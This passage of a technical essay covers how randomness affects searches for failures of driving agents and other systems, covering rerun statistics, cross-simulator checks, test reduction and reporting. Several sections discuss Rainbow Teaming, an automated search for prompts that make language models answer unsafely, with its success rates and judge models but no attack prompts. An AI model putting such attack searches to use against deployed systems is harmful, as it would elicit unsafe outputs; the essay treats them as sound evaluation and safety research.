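A descriptor has no worst value to keep, and the average of its values may not match any run, as in the earlier cut-in with two outcomes. Suppose the impact speed is 0.15 in half of the runs, when the second car brushes the agent from behind, and 0.85 in the other half, when the agent hits the second car. The average of 0.5 puts the scenario among medium-speed crashes, which it never causes.

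With four runs, the average matches a real outcome only if all four agree, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise the average is 0.325, 0.5 or 0.675, so near-copies of this scenario can fill three cells with crashes that no run produced.

The median is no more reliable here. With an odd number of runs, it equals whichever speed occurred more often, so a second set of runs has a 50% chance of moving the scenario seven cells. With an even number of runs and a tie, the median is usually defined as the midpoint of the two speeds, which is again 0.5.

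Flageat and colleagues treat the rare outcome in their two-outcome benchmark tasks as a disturbance that distorts the estimate. This makes sense for a robot arm that should reach a certain point, but in a search for failures, the rare outcome may be the crash the team is looking for.

A team can avoid the problem by storing how often a scenario's runs land in each cell. For the scenario above, 20 runs might give ten crashes in the cell for speeds of 0.1 to 0.2, with an average damage of 0.15, and ten in the cell for 0.8 to 0.9, with an average damage of 0.80. The scenario can then compete in both cells, using the average damage from the runs that landed in each, and the archive records the share of runs alongside it. This takes little extra storage, since 20 runs can reach at most 20 cells. However, the scenario now counts twice in the QD-Score, so the total can't be compared with an ordinary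 archive's.

A further step is to file every failing run separately. Each entry is then one observed crash, with its scenario, seed and log, so averaging cannot remove a crash from the archive. Plain MAP-Elites already comes close to this, but it uses the single run to describe the scenario. However, erratic scenarios take up more of the grid. If the 20 runs of one scenario scatter over 12 cells, that scenario can occupy all 12, and the search will select for the most extreme run in each.

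Letting a scenario enter a cell only if at least two of its runs land there removes most accidental entries. With 20 runs per scenario, an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs would enter the archive 1.7% of the time instead of 18%. An outcome that occurs in 10% of runs would enter 61% of the time instead of 88%. A safety team may not want to lose the crashes this rule excludes, so it could keep single-run entries in a separate list until it has time to rerun them.

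### Making the random draw part of the candidate

The alternative to all these options is to include the random inputs in the candidate, which then consists of a scenario $x$ and one draw $\omega$ of everything random in the test. The simplest way to do this is to store the seed. If nothing else varies, the pair has a single fitness and descriptor, so one run is enough to place it in the archive.

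Adaptive stress testing searches over the random inputs themselves. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft. It found near collisions much more effectively than plain random simulation, and the ones it found were likelier to occur. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method in full. A learning algorithm plays the part of an adversary and chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at every time step, for example how sharply the other pilot turns. It looks for the likeliest sequence that ends in a failure:

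$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the final state being a failure}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $p$ comes from a model of how pilots, wind or sensors normally behave. The algorithm learns from three kinds of reward:

- after each step, it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so an unusual disturbance costs more than an ordinary one;
- if the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the aircraft stayed apart;
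- if the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.

With a large enough bonus, any failure outranks any near miss, and the distance only guides the search. This fixes the earlier scoring, which could rank a steady near miss above a severe crash.

Some simulators do not expose their state or disturbances. The collision-avoidance prototype, for instance, came as compiled software, so Lee and colleagues let the algorithm choose a seed for each step, which fixes the disturbance drawn in that step. The algorithm returns to a promising moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds that led there. It outputs a list of seeds that reproduces the failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses seeds in the same way, while *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) sets the disturbances directly.

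For a search that works by mutation, specifying the disturbances directly is better than specifying a random seed. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated draws, so mutating one into the other amounts to starting again at random, whereas a list of braking values can be changed slightly. The list can be long, however. One value for each of 200 time steps adds 200 numbers to a candidate that otherwise has three.

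In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. They found near collisions in 18 of the encounters, meaning the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft.

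Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to systems assembled from parts whose internal state is not visible. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, they trained an adversary that steers several ships toward one with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary uses earlier observations to make up for what it cannot observe. It worked across different encounters, and they could also use it against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

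### What the likelihood measures

Sitorus and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing performs the second, but readers can easily mistake its result for the probability of failure. The near collision during the climb has a likelihood of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is a probability density for one exact sequence of disturbances. The probability of failure sums over all sequences that end in failure, including the many that differ only slightly from this one.

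The most likely disturbance that causes a crash may not produce the most likely type of crash. Suppose the outcome depends on one normally distributed disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent hits a truck whenever the disturbance exceeds 2, and hits a barrier only when it lies between 1.90 and 1.91. Among the values that cause a crash, 1.90 has the highest probability density (0.066, compared with 0.054 at 2), so the method would return the barrier crash. But the truck crash has a probability of 2.3%, about 35 times that of the barrier crash.

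Densities are also awkward to compare between encounters. Lee and colleagues describe another near collision, in which one aircraft turned fast and the other descended fast, as very unlikely in operation, yet its density was about 12 times that of the near collision during the climb.

The search found a near collision in 18% of the encounters it tried, but that share is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters from the same statistical model, another version of the system had a near collision in about 0.017%.

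### When the seed does not reproduce the run

Lee and colleagues assume that the seed controls all randomness in the simulator, which is not true of CARLA. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could find in CARLA and still saw verdicts change in up to 40% of tests. A stored seed therefore fixes only part of the randomness, and each pair of scenario and seed has its own failure probability.

Nondeterminism in the simulator affects the version that searches over seeds more than it affects a simple replay, because that version identifies each moment in the simulation by the seeds that led there. If replaying those seeds gives a slightly different position each time, the algorithm averages rewards from different situations as though they were one. Recorded disturbances are a little more robust because they specify the second car's braking directly, but they do not control the order in which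 the simulator's threads run.

### A bad scenario or a bad draw

Even with perfect replay, a search that keeps one seed can fit the scenario to the random noise that seed produces. Suppose that under seed 41 the laser scanner misses the second car 3.2 seconds into the run. The search will move the cut-in to 3.2 seconds, because the agent cannot see the car then. The resulting candidate crashes in every replay with seed 41, but might crash in only 1% of runs with other seeds.

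*AL-SPCE* (2025), a paper on the reliability of models with random behavior, gives a quantity that separates the two cases, the conditional failure probability $s(x)$. This is the chance of failure for a fixed input $x$ when only the model's own randomness varies. A scenario with a high $s(x)$ fails under almost any random draw, whereas one with a low $s(x)$ fails under only a few. In the example, $s(x)$ is 0.01, although the pair of scenario and seed fails every time.

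A failure that occurs only under some random disturbances can still expose a fault in the agent, such as losing track of a car after one missed scan. But finding one such failure is weak evidence of a fault, because a search that can choose disturbances freely enough can make almost any scenario fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore search for likely disturbances and do not stop at the first failure.

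The failure rate of a scenario is also different from the failure rate of the agent on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the latter as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet in operation. In the notation of *AL-SPCE*, this is the average of $s(x)$ over that distribution:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_X[s(X)]$$

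Averaging $s(x)$ over an archive does not give this figure, because the search selected scenarios for their failures, regardless of how often those scenarios occur on the road.

The team can check whether a crash depends on the scenario or the random draw by rerunning the scenario 20 times with its original seed and 20 times with new ones. If it crashes in all 20 runs with the original seed and in 19 with new seeds, the scenario is the cause. If it crashes in all 20 with the original seed but in only one with new seeds, the failure depends on the random draw, and the original seed reproduces it reliably for debugging. If it crashes in only 11 runs with the original seed, the seed does not control everything that affects the outcome, and the engineer will also need the log of a failing run.

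## Checking and simplifying an archived failure

A crash that recurs with new seeds may still come from a quirk of the simulator, and much of the scenario may be irrelevant to the crash. A full check therefore has four steps, each of which rules out a different explanation of the archived crash.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Replay with the original seed | The stored record is incomplete or wrong |
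| Reruns with fresh seeds | The crash needed one unlucky random draw |
| Reruns in a second simulator | The crash comes from a quirk of one simulator |
| Reduction to the smallest scenario that still fails | Irrelevant cars, events or minutes seem to be part of the cause |

The later steps take more work per crash, so it pays to drop doubtful entries early.

### Replaying the original run

A replay uses the same scenario, seed, agent version and simulator version as the run that produced the archived crash. If it matches the original log up to the impact, the team has stored everything it needs. If it doesn't, a few more replays usually show why. If five replays match each other but not the log, something has probably changed since the search, such as a setting or the agent's software. If the replays differ from each other, the software is nondeterministic, for example because of thread scheduling.

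A simulator glitch can replay perfectly, so a successful replay does not prove that the crash is real. Someone should also watch the run. Replays never count toward the recurrence rate, because they all use the same random draw.

### Why the discovery run does not count

Suppose a search runs 10,000 scenarios once each, and each scenario has a 0.1% chance of crashing on any run. About ten will crash. If ten do, and they land in different cells, all ten enter the archive with a record of one crash in one run. Each still has a 0.1% chance of crashing on its next run. If the team reruns each of the ten 20 times, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 reruns crashes.

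The recurrence rate therefore leaves out the discovery run and every other run that influenced what the search kept, including those whose results are stored in a method such as Extract-MAP-Elites.

The discovery run does help identify scenarios that deserve a closer look. Suppose instead that ten of the 10,000 scenarios crash half the time and the other 9,990 crash once in 1,000 runs. The search will record about five crashes of the frequent kind and ten of the rare kind. After one fresh rerun of each, a scenario that crashes again is almost certainly (99.6%) one of the frequent ones. A scenario that doesn't crash again still has a one-in-five chance of being a frequent one, so a single pass is a poor reason to drop it.

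### How many fresh reruns

If a crash recurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the number of reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True recurrence rate | Reruns needed | Time at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days |

By the same calculation, if 29 reruns produce no crash, the team can be 95% confident that the recurrence rate is below 10%, but a rate of 5% remains quite possible.

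Estimating the rate takes more reruns than seeing one recurrence. Three crashes in ten reruns suggest a rate of 30%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more crashes in ten would have a 2.5% probability if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper limit. The interval narrows to 15–49% with nine crashes in 30 reruns and to 21–40% with 30 in 100. Crash G from the earlier table, with two crashes in 20 reruns, has an interval of 1–32%. Crash E recurred in all 20 reruns, but its interval still extends down to 83%.

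These intervals assume the team fixed the number of reruns in advance. Many engineers would instead rerun a crash until it happens again and then stop. If they then estimate the crash rate as one divided by the number of reruns, a crash with a true rate of 10% gets an average estimate of 26%, because lucky early recurrences pull the average up.

Choosing the most reproducible entries afterward causes a similar error. If 100 crashes each recur in 30% of runs and the team reruns each one ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one will recur seven or more times. That crash would look like the best one to debug, but it would probably recur only about three times in another ten reruns.

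The reruns also need about the same machine load as the search, since load affects how exactly CARLA repeats.

### Predicting which failures will vary

Running each of 100 archived crashes 29 times takes ten days on one machine, so it would help to know which ones need the most reruns. One of the classifiers Amini and colleagues used to save reruns predicts this from a single run, using the scenario's settings and that run's fitness values. They counted a test as flaky if at least one of its fitness functions varied by more than the 5% threshold.

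In the table, precision is the share of flagged tests that really vary, and recall is the share of varying tests that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column shows results for a simple rule that runs each test twice and flags it if the fitness values differ by more than the same threshold.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the two-run rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
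| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 89% | 93% | 85% | 54% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 92% | 76% | 82% | 61% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 100% | 93% | 96% | 83% |

The F1 of 85% is lower than the 91% calculated from the precision and recall, perhaps because it is an average over five separate test splits.

High F1 scores are easier to reach when most tests are flaky. With CARLA's autopilot, at least 64.5% of tests were flaky, so flagging every test as flaky would give an F1 of at least 78%. In BeamNG it would give at least 81%. With Pylot it would give at most 59%, so the classifier's 82% there is the strongest of the three results.

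A team should test these predictions on its own archive of failures before relying on them, because they cover changes in fitness, not changes in verdict. The training tests were also random, whereas an archive holds unusual cases that a search selected.

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) report a related problem in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. Their tool, SDC-Scissor, predicts from the shape of a road whether a car will leave its lane, and its predictions got worse when they trained it on one driving agent and applied it to another. A flakiness classifier is a reasonable way to choose which crashes to rerun first, but it cannot replace the reruns.

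### Running the failure in a second simulator

Rerunning a failure with new seeds cannot reveal flaws in the simulator, because every rerun has the same flaws. For example, if the physics engine models tire grip badly in tight bends, the car will leave the road there whatever the seed.

Sorokin and colleagues measured how many failures carry over to another simulator. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Some searches ran in one simulator, while others used a method they call MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators and favors roads on which both agree. They then ran three failing roads from each failing cell five times in every simulator the search had not used, and again counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

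On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 70% for MultiSim. This comparison is biased toward MultiSim, because its failures had to recur in only one more simulator, while single-simulator failures had to recur in two. Comparing the number of valid failures avoids this bias, since every valid failure occurred in all three simulators. For one of the networks, DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching with the best pair of simulators.

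The results also depended heavily on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 but only about 26% for a network called TCP. A failure that occurs in two simulators is therefore not guaranteed to occur in a third.

Requiring five failures out of five runs removes most intermittent failures. A road on which the car fails in 90% of runs meets this standard 59% of the time, and a road with a 50% failure rate meets it only 3% of the time. If a crash recurs in 30% of runs in the first simulator, it makes more sense to run the same road equally often in the second simulator and compare the two crash rates.

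A failure that does not recur in the second simulator may still be real. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity than in the other two simulators. They also trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and the roads it flagged lay in cells between failing and passing cells. In these borderline cases, a small difference in handling can decide the outcome, and nobody knows in advance which simulator is closer to the real car.

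A simplified simulator is a poor choice for this check. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, detailed one. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but almost all the agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the failures in the simplified simulator, 6.5% recurred in the detailed one for one system and 9.3% for the other.

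According to the paper's text, the simplified simulator misses failures more often than it reports false ones, which does not fit these percentages. If the two kinds of disagreement were swapped in the paper, the shares would be 11% and 25%, still low.

Passing in the simplified simulator is weak evidence of safety too. SimFusion predicts when the two simulators will agree and uses the detailed one only when they may disagree. Among sampled scenarios that passed in the simplified simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for an emergency-braking task and 16% for a highway task. The method still found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone. A simplified simulator can therefore help a search test more scenarios, but the team needs the detailed one to confirm what it finds.

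### Reducing a failing test when outcomes vary

Delta debugging, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, shortens a failing test automatically. It removes part of the test, runs the rest, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

The method assumes that one run is enough to tell whether a version fails. If a crash recurs in half of all runs, a correct cut has a 50% chance of being wrongly rejected. A reduction that needs five correct cuts in a row has only about a 3% chance of avoiding this.

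Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging to tests of this kind. Their basic version works as follows:

1. Run the original test repeatedly and group its failures into clusters, since one test can fail in several ways. Keep the largest cluster as the target.
2. Cut off everything after the moment of failure.
3. Remove the first half of what is left and run the remainder 30 times.
4. Compare these runs with the original. Fisher's exact test compares how often the target failure occurs, and the Mann-Whitney U test compares what the failures look like.
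5. If the shorter test fails about as often and in the same way, keep it and try a smaller cut. Otherwise, put part of the removed section back.
6. Stop when the next cut would be smaller than one element.

Step 4 can give the wrong result even with thirty runs. As Valle and colleagues describe the rule, a shorter test passes the frequency check if the odds ratio is below 1.68. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shorter test must fail in at least 12. A shorter test with the same true failure rate of 50% would be rejected 10% of the time, and one with a true rate of only 30% would pass 16% of the time. The check on what the failures look like is weakest for rare failures, because a few failing runs seldom show a significant difference even when one exists.

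Choosing the largest cluster is also questionable for safety work. Valle and colleagues assume that the most frequent failure is the most critical. In the earlier cut-in example, with a mild impact in 60% of runs and a severe one in 40%, their method would reduce only the mild crash. A safety team should reduce each cluster separately.

### Fewer runs per reduction

Running every shortened test 30 times is slow. An elevator test with about 4,000 passengers can take 12 halvings, or 360 runs. Valle and colleagues built a faster method that runs each shortened test once and keeps cutting as long as the failure looks like the original. It makes the 30 runs only at the end or when a cut seems to have lost the failure. If that check fails, the method goes back to an earlier version of the test. When every cut works, 12 halvings take 42 runs.

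They tried both versions on the elevator dispatcher and the wheeled robot described earlier. The elevator tests were six full days of real traffic in two buildings, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers each. The robot drove on three tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. They ran each version ten times on each test.

Each figure in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen reduction by the faster version beats one by the basic version, with ties counting as half. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

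| Test | Took less time | Cut more of the test | Result failed more reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator 1 | 73% | 81%* | 76%* |
| Elevator 2 | 64% | 69% | 54% |
| Elevator 3 | 62% | 64% | 55% |
| Elevator 4 | 59% | 62% | 55% |
| Elevator 5 | 92%* | 79%* | 60% |
| Elevator 6 | 74%* | 77%* | 66% |
| Robot, circuit 1 | 89%* | 92%* | 58% |
| Robot, circuit 2 | 70% | 85%* | 65% |
| Robot, circuit 3 | 56% | 56% | 46% |

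The faster version had the lower median time on all nine tests, but the difference was significant on only three. In the elevator tests it helped most when the failure came late, after at least 200 seconds of simulation, because there was more to remove and each run took longer.

A third version starts cutting from moments when all elevators stand still, so the shortened test begins in a well-defined state. It removed significantly more than the faster version on one elevator test, but took about 43 minutes longer on another. It made no significant difference for the robot, which rarely stands still in the same place.

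### Why shorter tests fail more reliably

Valle and colleagues found that the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals in every case. On three of the elevator tests, both versions reached a median recurrence rate of 100%. For the robot, the faster version reached a median of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

They attribute this to random differences, unrelated to the fault, that accumulate over a long run. Removing the early part gives the run fewer chances to diverge. This explanation is plausible, and it means an engineer needs fewer passing runs to confirm a fix.

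The robot results may have another cause. A shortened robot test starts from a position and heading that the robot reached partway through an earlier run. Suppose the robot drifts to the left in 20% of runs and leaves the track at a later bend only if it has drifted. The full test fails 20% of the time. A short test that starts just before the bend, with the robot already too far left, fails almost every time. This makes the bend easy to study but leaves out the drift, which may be the real fault.

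The recurrence rate of a shortened test shows how useful the test is for debugging, not how often the original scenario fails, so the team needs to keep both rates. It should also measure the shortened test's rate with new runs, since the reduction kept that version partly because its earlier runs happened to fail often enough.

Each crash candidate in the running example has only three numbers, so the team can't shorten the candidate itself, but it can remove background cars, pedestrians and the seconds before the cut-in. Removing a car can change which random numbers the remaining drivers receive, even with the same seed, so the team should test each simplified scenario with many seeds. It should also check that the impact speed and offset still fall in the archived cell, because the simplified scenario may produce a different kind of crash.

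### Discarding flaky failures

Some researchers remove any test whose verdict changes between runs. According to Amini and colleagues, the SDC-Scissor study found 1% to 5% of its tests to be flaky and excluded them. That is reasonable for SDC-Scissor, which is trained on tests labeled safe or unsafe, because a test that receives both verdicts has no correct label. The tests also used a single car on an empty road, a setting in which few verdicts change.

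Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024), who present *SensoDat*, a dataset of 32,580 simulated driving tests, write that flaky tests can make an automated software build fail and so delay a release. They add that these tests don't necessarily reveal a bug, because the test code alone may cause the results to vary.

For an archive of failures, the same practice removes much of what a safety team is looking for. A test that crashes in 90% of runs has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten reruns, and a 96% chance in 30. Under a strict rule, the team would discard it for a single pass. Checking more carefully, with more reruns, makes this more likely. In the BeamNG town set-up, where the verdict on distance to other vehicles changed in 74% of tests, the rule would discard most of the data.

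Amini and colleagues examined videos of 40 flaky tests and found that only one broke basic physics, which is also a reason to keep the other 39. The reason is weaker for 11 of those 39, which showed unstable control, such as a car that suddenly began to turn in circles. All 11 involved CARLA's built-in autopilot, and Amini and colleagues themselves suspect the simulator.

A better solution is to take intermittent failures out of the automated build but leave them in the archive with their rerun counts. If a run breaks the laws of physics, the team can delete it and calculate the recurrence rate from the others. The team has to inspect passing runs just as closely, because deleting physically impossible runs only when they crash would make the rate too low.

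## Reporting discovered failures

Most people who hear about a failure archive never open it and only read a claim such as "the search found 60 kinds of crash". The reliability of such a claim depends on how the search handled randomness, which varies widely among published searches.

### How published searches handle randomness

Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for situations in which a robot arm fails to help a person steering it with a joystick. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, looked for mazes and Super Mario levels that bring out different behavior in a game-playing agent, including failures. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used a method called MADRID to look for football positions from which a strong agent, TiZero, does worse than a reference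 agent, usually a weaker one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, searched for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers.

| Study | Runs per candidate | What decides the cell | Elites rerun after the search | Basis of the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis | 1, in a deterministic set-up | distance between objects; errors in the user's input | some replayed to find the cause, some reproduced on a real robot | values from the search |
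| Bhatt and colleagues | 50 (mazes) or 5 (Mario) | number of walls or sky tiles; average path length or number of jumps | main text reports none | averages from the search |
| Samvelyan and colleagues (MADRID) | 4 | where the ball starts | paper reports none | averages from the search |
| Samvelyan and colleagues (Rainbow Teaming) | 1 answer, which a judge model compares several times with the elite's | risk category and attack style, chosen before the prompt is written | prompts sent again, four answers each, to test transfer between models | final prompts, scored by two other models |

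None of these main results comes from a corrected archive. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not need one because their scenarios give the same result every time. They also explained their failures more fully than the others did. They traced two failures to the robot's cost function, and when they removed one term from it, the robot reached the right object in both cases.

Newer searches vary just as much in how they repeat runs. Zhao and colleagues (2026) run each candidate four times, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues (2025) run each one 20 times, and Sorokin and colleagues (2025) rerun a sample of failures after the search. Osikowicz and colleagues write that most driving studies using CARLA do not report flaky results, and they attribute this to researchers being unaware of the problem.

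In MADRID the cell depends only on where the ball starts, so noise cannot put a candidate in the wrong cell. The same is true of Rainbow Teaming, though the language model may write a prompt that doesn't fit the category it was asked for. However, a cell assigned this way doesn't describe what the agent did. MADRID's grid has 160 ball positions for each of 51 reference agents, or 8,160 cells. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-ranking positions and described 11 kinds of mistake, such as passing to an offside player.

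With either kind of cell, a position can still score well by luck. MADRID scores a position by how much better the reference agent does than TiZero, averaged over four repetitions. Suppose the two are equally good from some position, and the difference in one repetition is +1 in 30% of cases, −1 in 30% and 0 in the rest. The average will be 0.75 or more about 5% of the time. If the search tries 20 such positions in one cell, there is a 65% chance that at least one will look like a serious weakness. The videos are good evidence that TiZero makes these mistakes, but much weaker evidence for the paper's remark that it makes some of them "frequently".

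Even 50 runs can be too few for a fine grid. In the maze study, the path length counts as 648 steps if the agent never reaches the goal, and each cell covers 4 steps. If an agent solves a maze in 48 steps half the time and fails otherwise, its average path length over 50 runs has a standard deviation of about 42 steps, or more than ten cells.

### Why filled cells are not distinct failures

A filled cell may not contain a failure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis score a scenario by how long the robot takes, with a limit of 10 seconds. In one of their test series, MAP-Elites filled 63% of 2,500 cells, and the total score works out to about 7.1 seconds per filled cell, so at most 71% of the filled cells can hold a scenario in which the robot ran out of time. They report the 63% as coverage, not as a number of failures, but a hurried reader could confuse the two.

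When the descriptor is noisy, one failure can also fill several cells. In the running example, the noise is 0.05 on both axes and cells are 0.1 wide. If the search tests 30 near-copies of a crash that lies at the center of its cell, in an empty part of the grid, the copies will fill about seven cells. A report that counts cells would then list about seven kinds of crash. Estimating each copy's descriptor from fifty reruns would place them all in one cell.

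Bhatt and colleagues measured a similar loss with a method that builds an archive from a neural network's predictions of what the agent will do, then simulates the candidates. When they simulated a whole predicted archive, the number of cells filled was only 47% of the number of entries in the maze domain and 41% in Mario. The error came from the predictions, not from run-to-run noise, but the number of filled cells shrinks for the same reason. Picking one entry from each block of neighboring cells raised the shares to 97% and 94%. Part of that gain is automatic, since a few entries spread over a large grid seldom collide.

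Copies can also fill cells without any noise. Rainbow Teaming discards a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched this filter off, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused its best prompts across many cells, and a standard measure of overlap between texts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Comparing the archives by success rate alone would therefore favor the one with more duplicates.

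A judge model can also inflate the count. In a test on cyberattack prompts, the automatic evaluation marked every prompt in the archives as malicious for all four target models. Human experts agreed for 94% and 92% of prompts on the two smaller models and for 80% on the two larger ones.

The count may also be too low. A cell holds one elite, so two crashes with different causes but the same impact speed and offset count as one. Misplaced entries can push out real ones, as in Flageat and colleagues' three-legged gait example. The number of filled cells is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of faults.

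These errors do not cancel when a team compares two archives. If the noise in the crash example fell by half, the 30 near-copies would fill about three cells instead of seven. A new agent version that drives a little more smoothly could produce that drop without fixing anything, and so could a less busy machine. Comparisons between search methods have the same problem. In the drone-swarm study by Engebraaten and colleagues, the archive built from one run per controller looked much larger than the one built from ten, but that lead disappeared in reruns. Osikowicz and colleagues warn that flaky scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions about which search method is better. They add that this does not invalidate earlier studies, since the effect depends on how flaky the scenarios were.

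### Repeating a failure and repeating a search

Most of these papers repeat the whole search with new seeds. Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran each search five times, as did Bhatt and colleagues, and both papers by Samvelyan and colleagues used three runs. Repeating the search shows how much a method's results depend on its random choices, but it gives little evidence about whether any particular failure will happen again.

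Repeating the search does not remove the bias from near-copies. Suppose five searches fill 60, 62, 59, 61 and 60 cells. The spread is small, but if near-copies inflate each count by half, all five are too high by about the same amount. Rerunning one crash 30 times gives a good estimate of how often that crash recurs but does not show whether another search would have found it.

With only a few search runs, the usual error bars understate the uncertainty even in the average. Rainbow Teaming reports a 92% success rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point over three runs. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from about 88% to 96%. With five runs, it extends 2.8 standard errors.

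Repeated searches are most useful when a team wants to say that a failure has disappeared. If a search finds a certain kind of crash 60% of the time, a new search on the same agent will miss it 40% of the time, so its absence from one new archive is weak evidence of a fix. If five new searches all miss it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because five searches would all miss a crash that was still there only 1% of the time. A report should state how often searches found each important failure, for example "found in four of five searches".

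Osikowicz and colleagues recommend comparing two ways of generating scenarios by running each method several times, running every generated scenario ten times, and applying a statistical test to the results. They accept that there will not always be enough time to do this.

### What each claim needs

A report on an archive usually makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
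|---|---|---|
| This failure exists | the full log of one failing run, which someone has inspected | a high score or a judge's label |
| It recurs at this rate | failures and total runs from fresh reruns, with an interval | the discovery run, or replays of its seed |
| It is of this kind | the descriptor of every rerun, and the share in each cell | an average descriptor |
| There are this many kinds | a corrected archive, a rule for merging near-copies, and the range over several searches | the number of filled cells |
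| The new version fixed it | both versions run equally often on the same fresh seeds, and a new search | the old archive replayed on the new version only |

The claim that a failure exists requires the least evidence. One valid run is enough, however rare the failure is, and a team should not drop the entry just because it lacks a recurrence rate.

A claim about the kind of failure needs more reruns when the outcomes vary more. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest at least twice as many runs as there are different outcomes. If ten runs of a scenario end in seven different ways, the team should do at least 14 runs in total, and probably many more if it wants to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

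The last claim in the table is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose 100 archived crashes each recur in 30% of runs. If the team replays each one once on a new version that behaves the same as the old one, about 70 will pass, and the update will seem to have fixed 70% of the crashes. The search archived these scenarios because they crashed once, but most would also pass if replayed on the old version. Rerunning the old version on the same seeds reveals the mistake.

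A model can also pass the old tests and still be easy to break. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on prompts from 12 of their archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The share that succeeded fell from 92% to 0.3%, according to one classifier, which is far too large a drop to be luck. But when they ran the whole search again on the improved model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. A report needs both results, because the first alone would make the model look almost immune to this kind of attack, and the second alone would hide how well the training worked on the prompts it was meant to stop.

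None of this evidence is usable unless the report also records the conditions:

- **Versions.** These include the agent, the simulator, the map and the code that computes the descriptor. For a language model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the temperature and the judge model belong here too. With an older safety-focused system prompt, the success rate of Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2 was 51% instead of 92%.
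- **Hardware and load.** Since load changes how exactly CARLA repeats, the report should give the machine and the number of simulators running on it at once, for the search and the reruns separately.
- **Seeds.** The report should list the seeds for the search and for the reruns, and say which parts of the test they control.
- **Traces.** A step-by-step log of what the agent observed and did lets another team see where its own replay departs from the original.
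- **Counts.** "Recurred in 3 of 10 runs" tells the reader more than "30%", because the reader can work out the interval. The report should also say whether the team set the number of runs beforehand.

The report should also state the rule for retrying crashed or frozen simulations. If a team repeats frozen runs without reporting it, and the simulator freezes more often after a collision, the recurrence rate will be too low.

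### A complete entry

The entry below reports the misplaced crash in the running example. The rerun results are invented but fit the noise assumed earlier. All intervals are 95% intervals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | the agent hits a car that cuts into its lane |
| Scenario | second car starts 18 m ahead in the left lane at 11 m/s and cuts in after 2.4 s |
| Recorded in the search | speed 0.62, offset 0.37, damage 0.71 |
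| Stored cell | speed 0.6–0.7, offset 0.3–0.4 |
| Versions | agent 3.1, CARLA 0.9.15, descriptor code 1.4 |
| Hardware | 16 simulators at once on one server, for the search and the reruns |
| Discovery run | seed 7; log and video saved; two engineers found no physics fault |
| Replays with seed 7 | 5 of 5 crashed, at speeds of 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Fresh reruns | 30, number set beforehand, seeds 1001 to 1030, all logs saved |
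| Recurrence rate | 30 of 30 (88–100%) |
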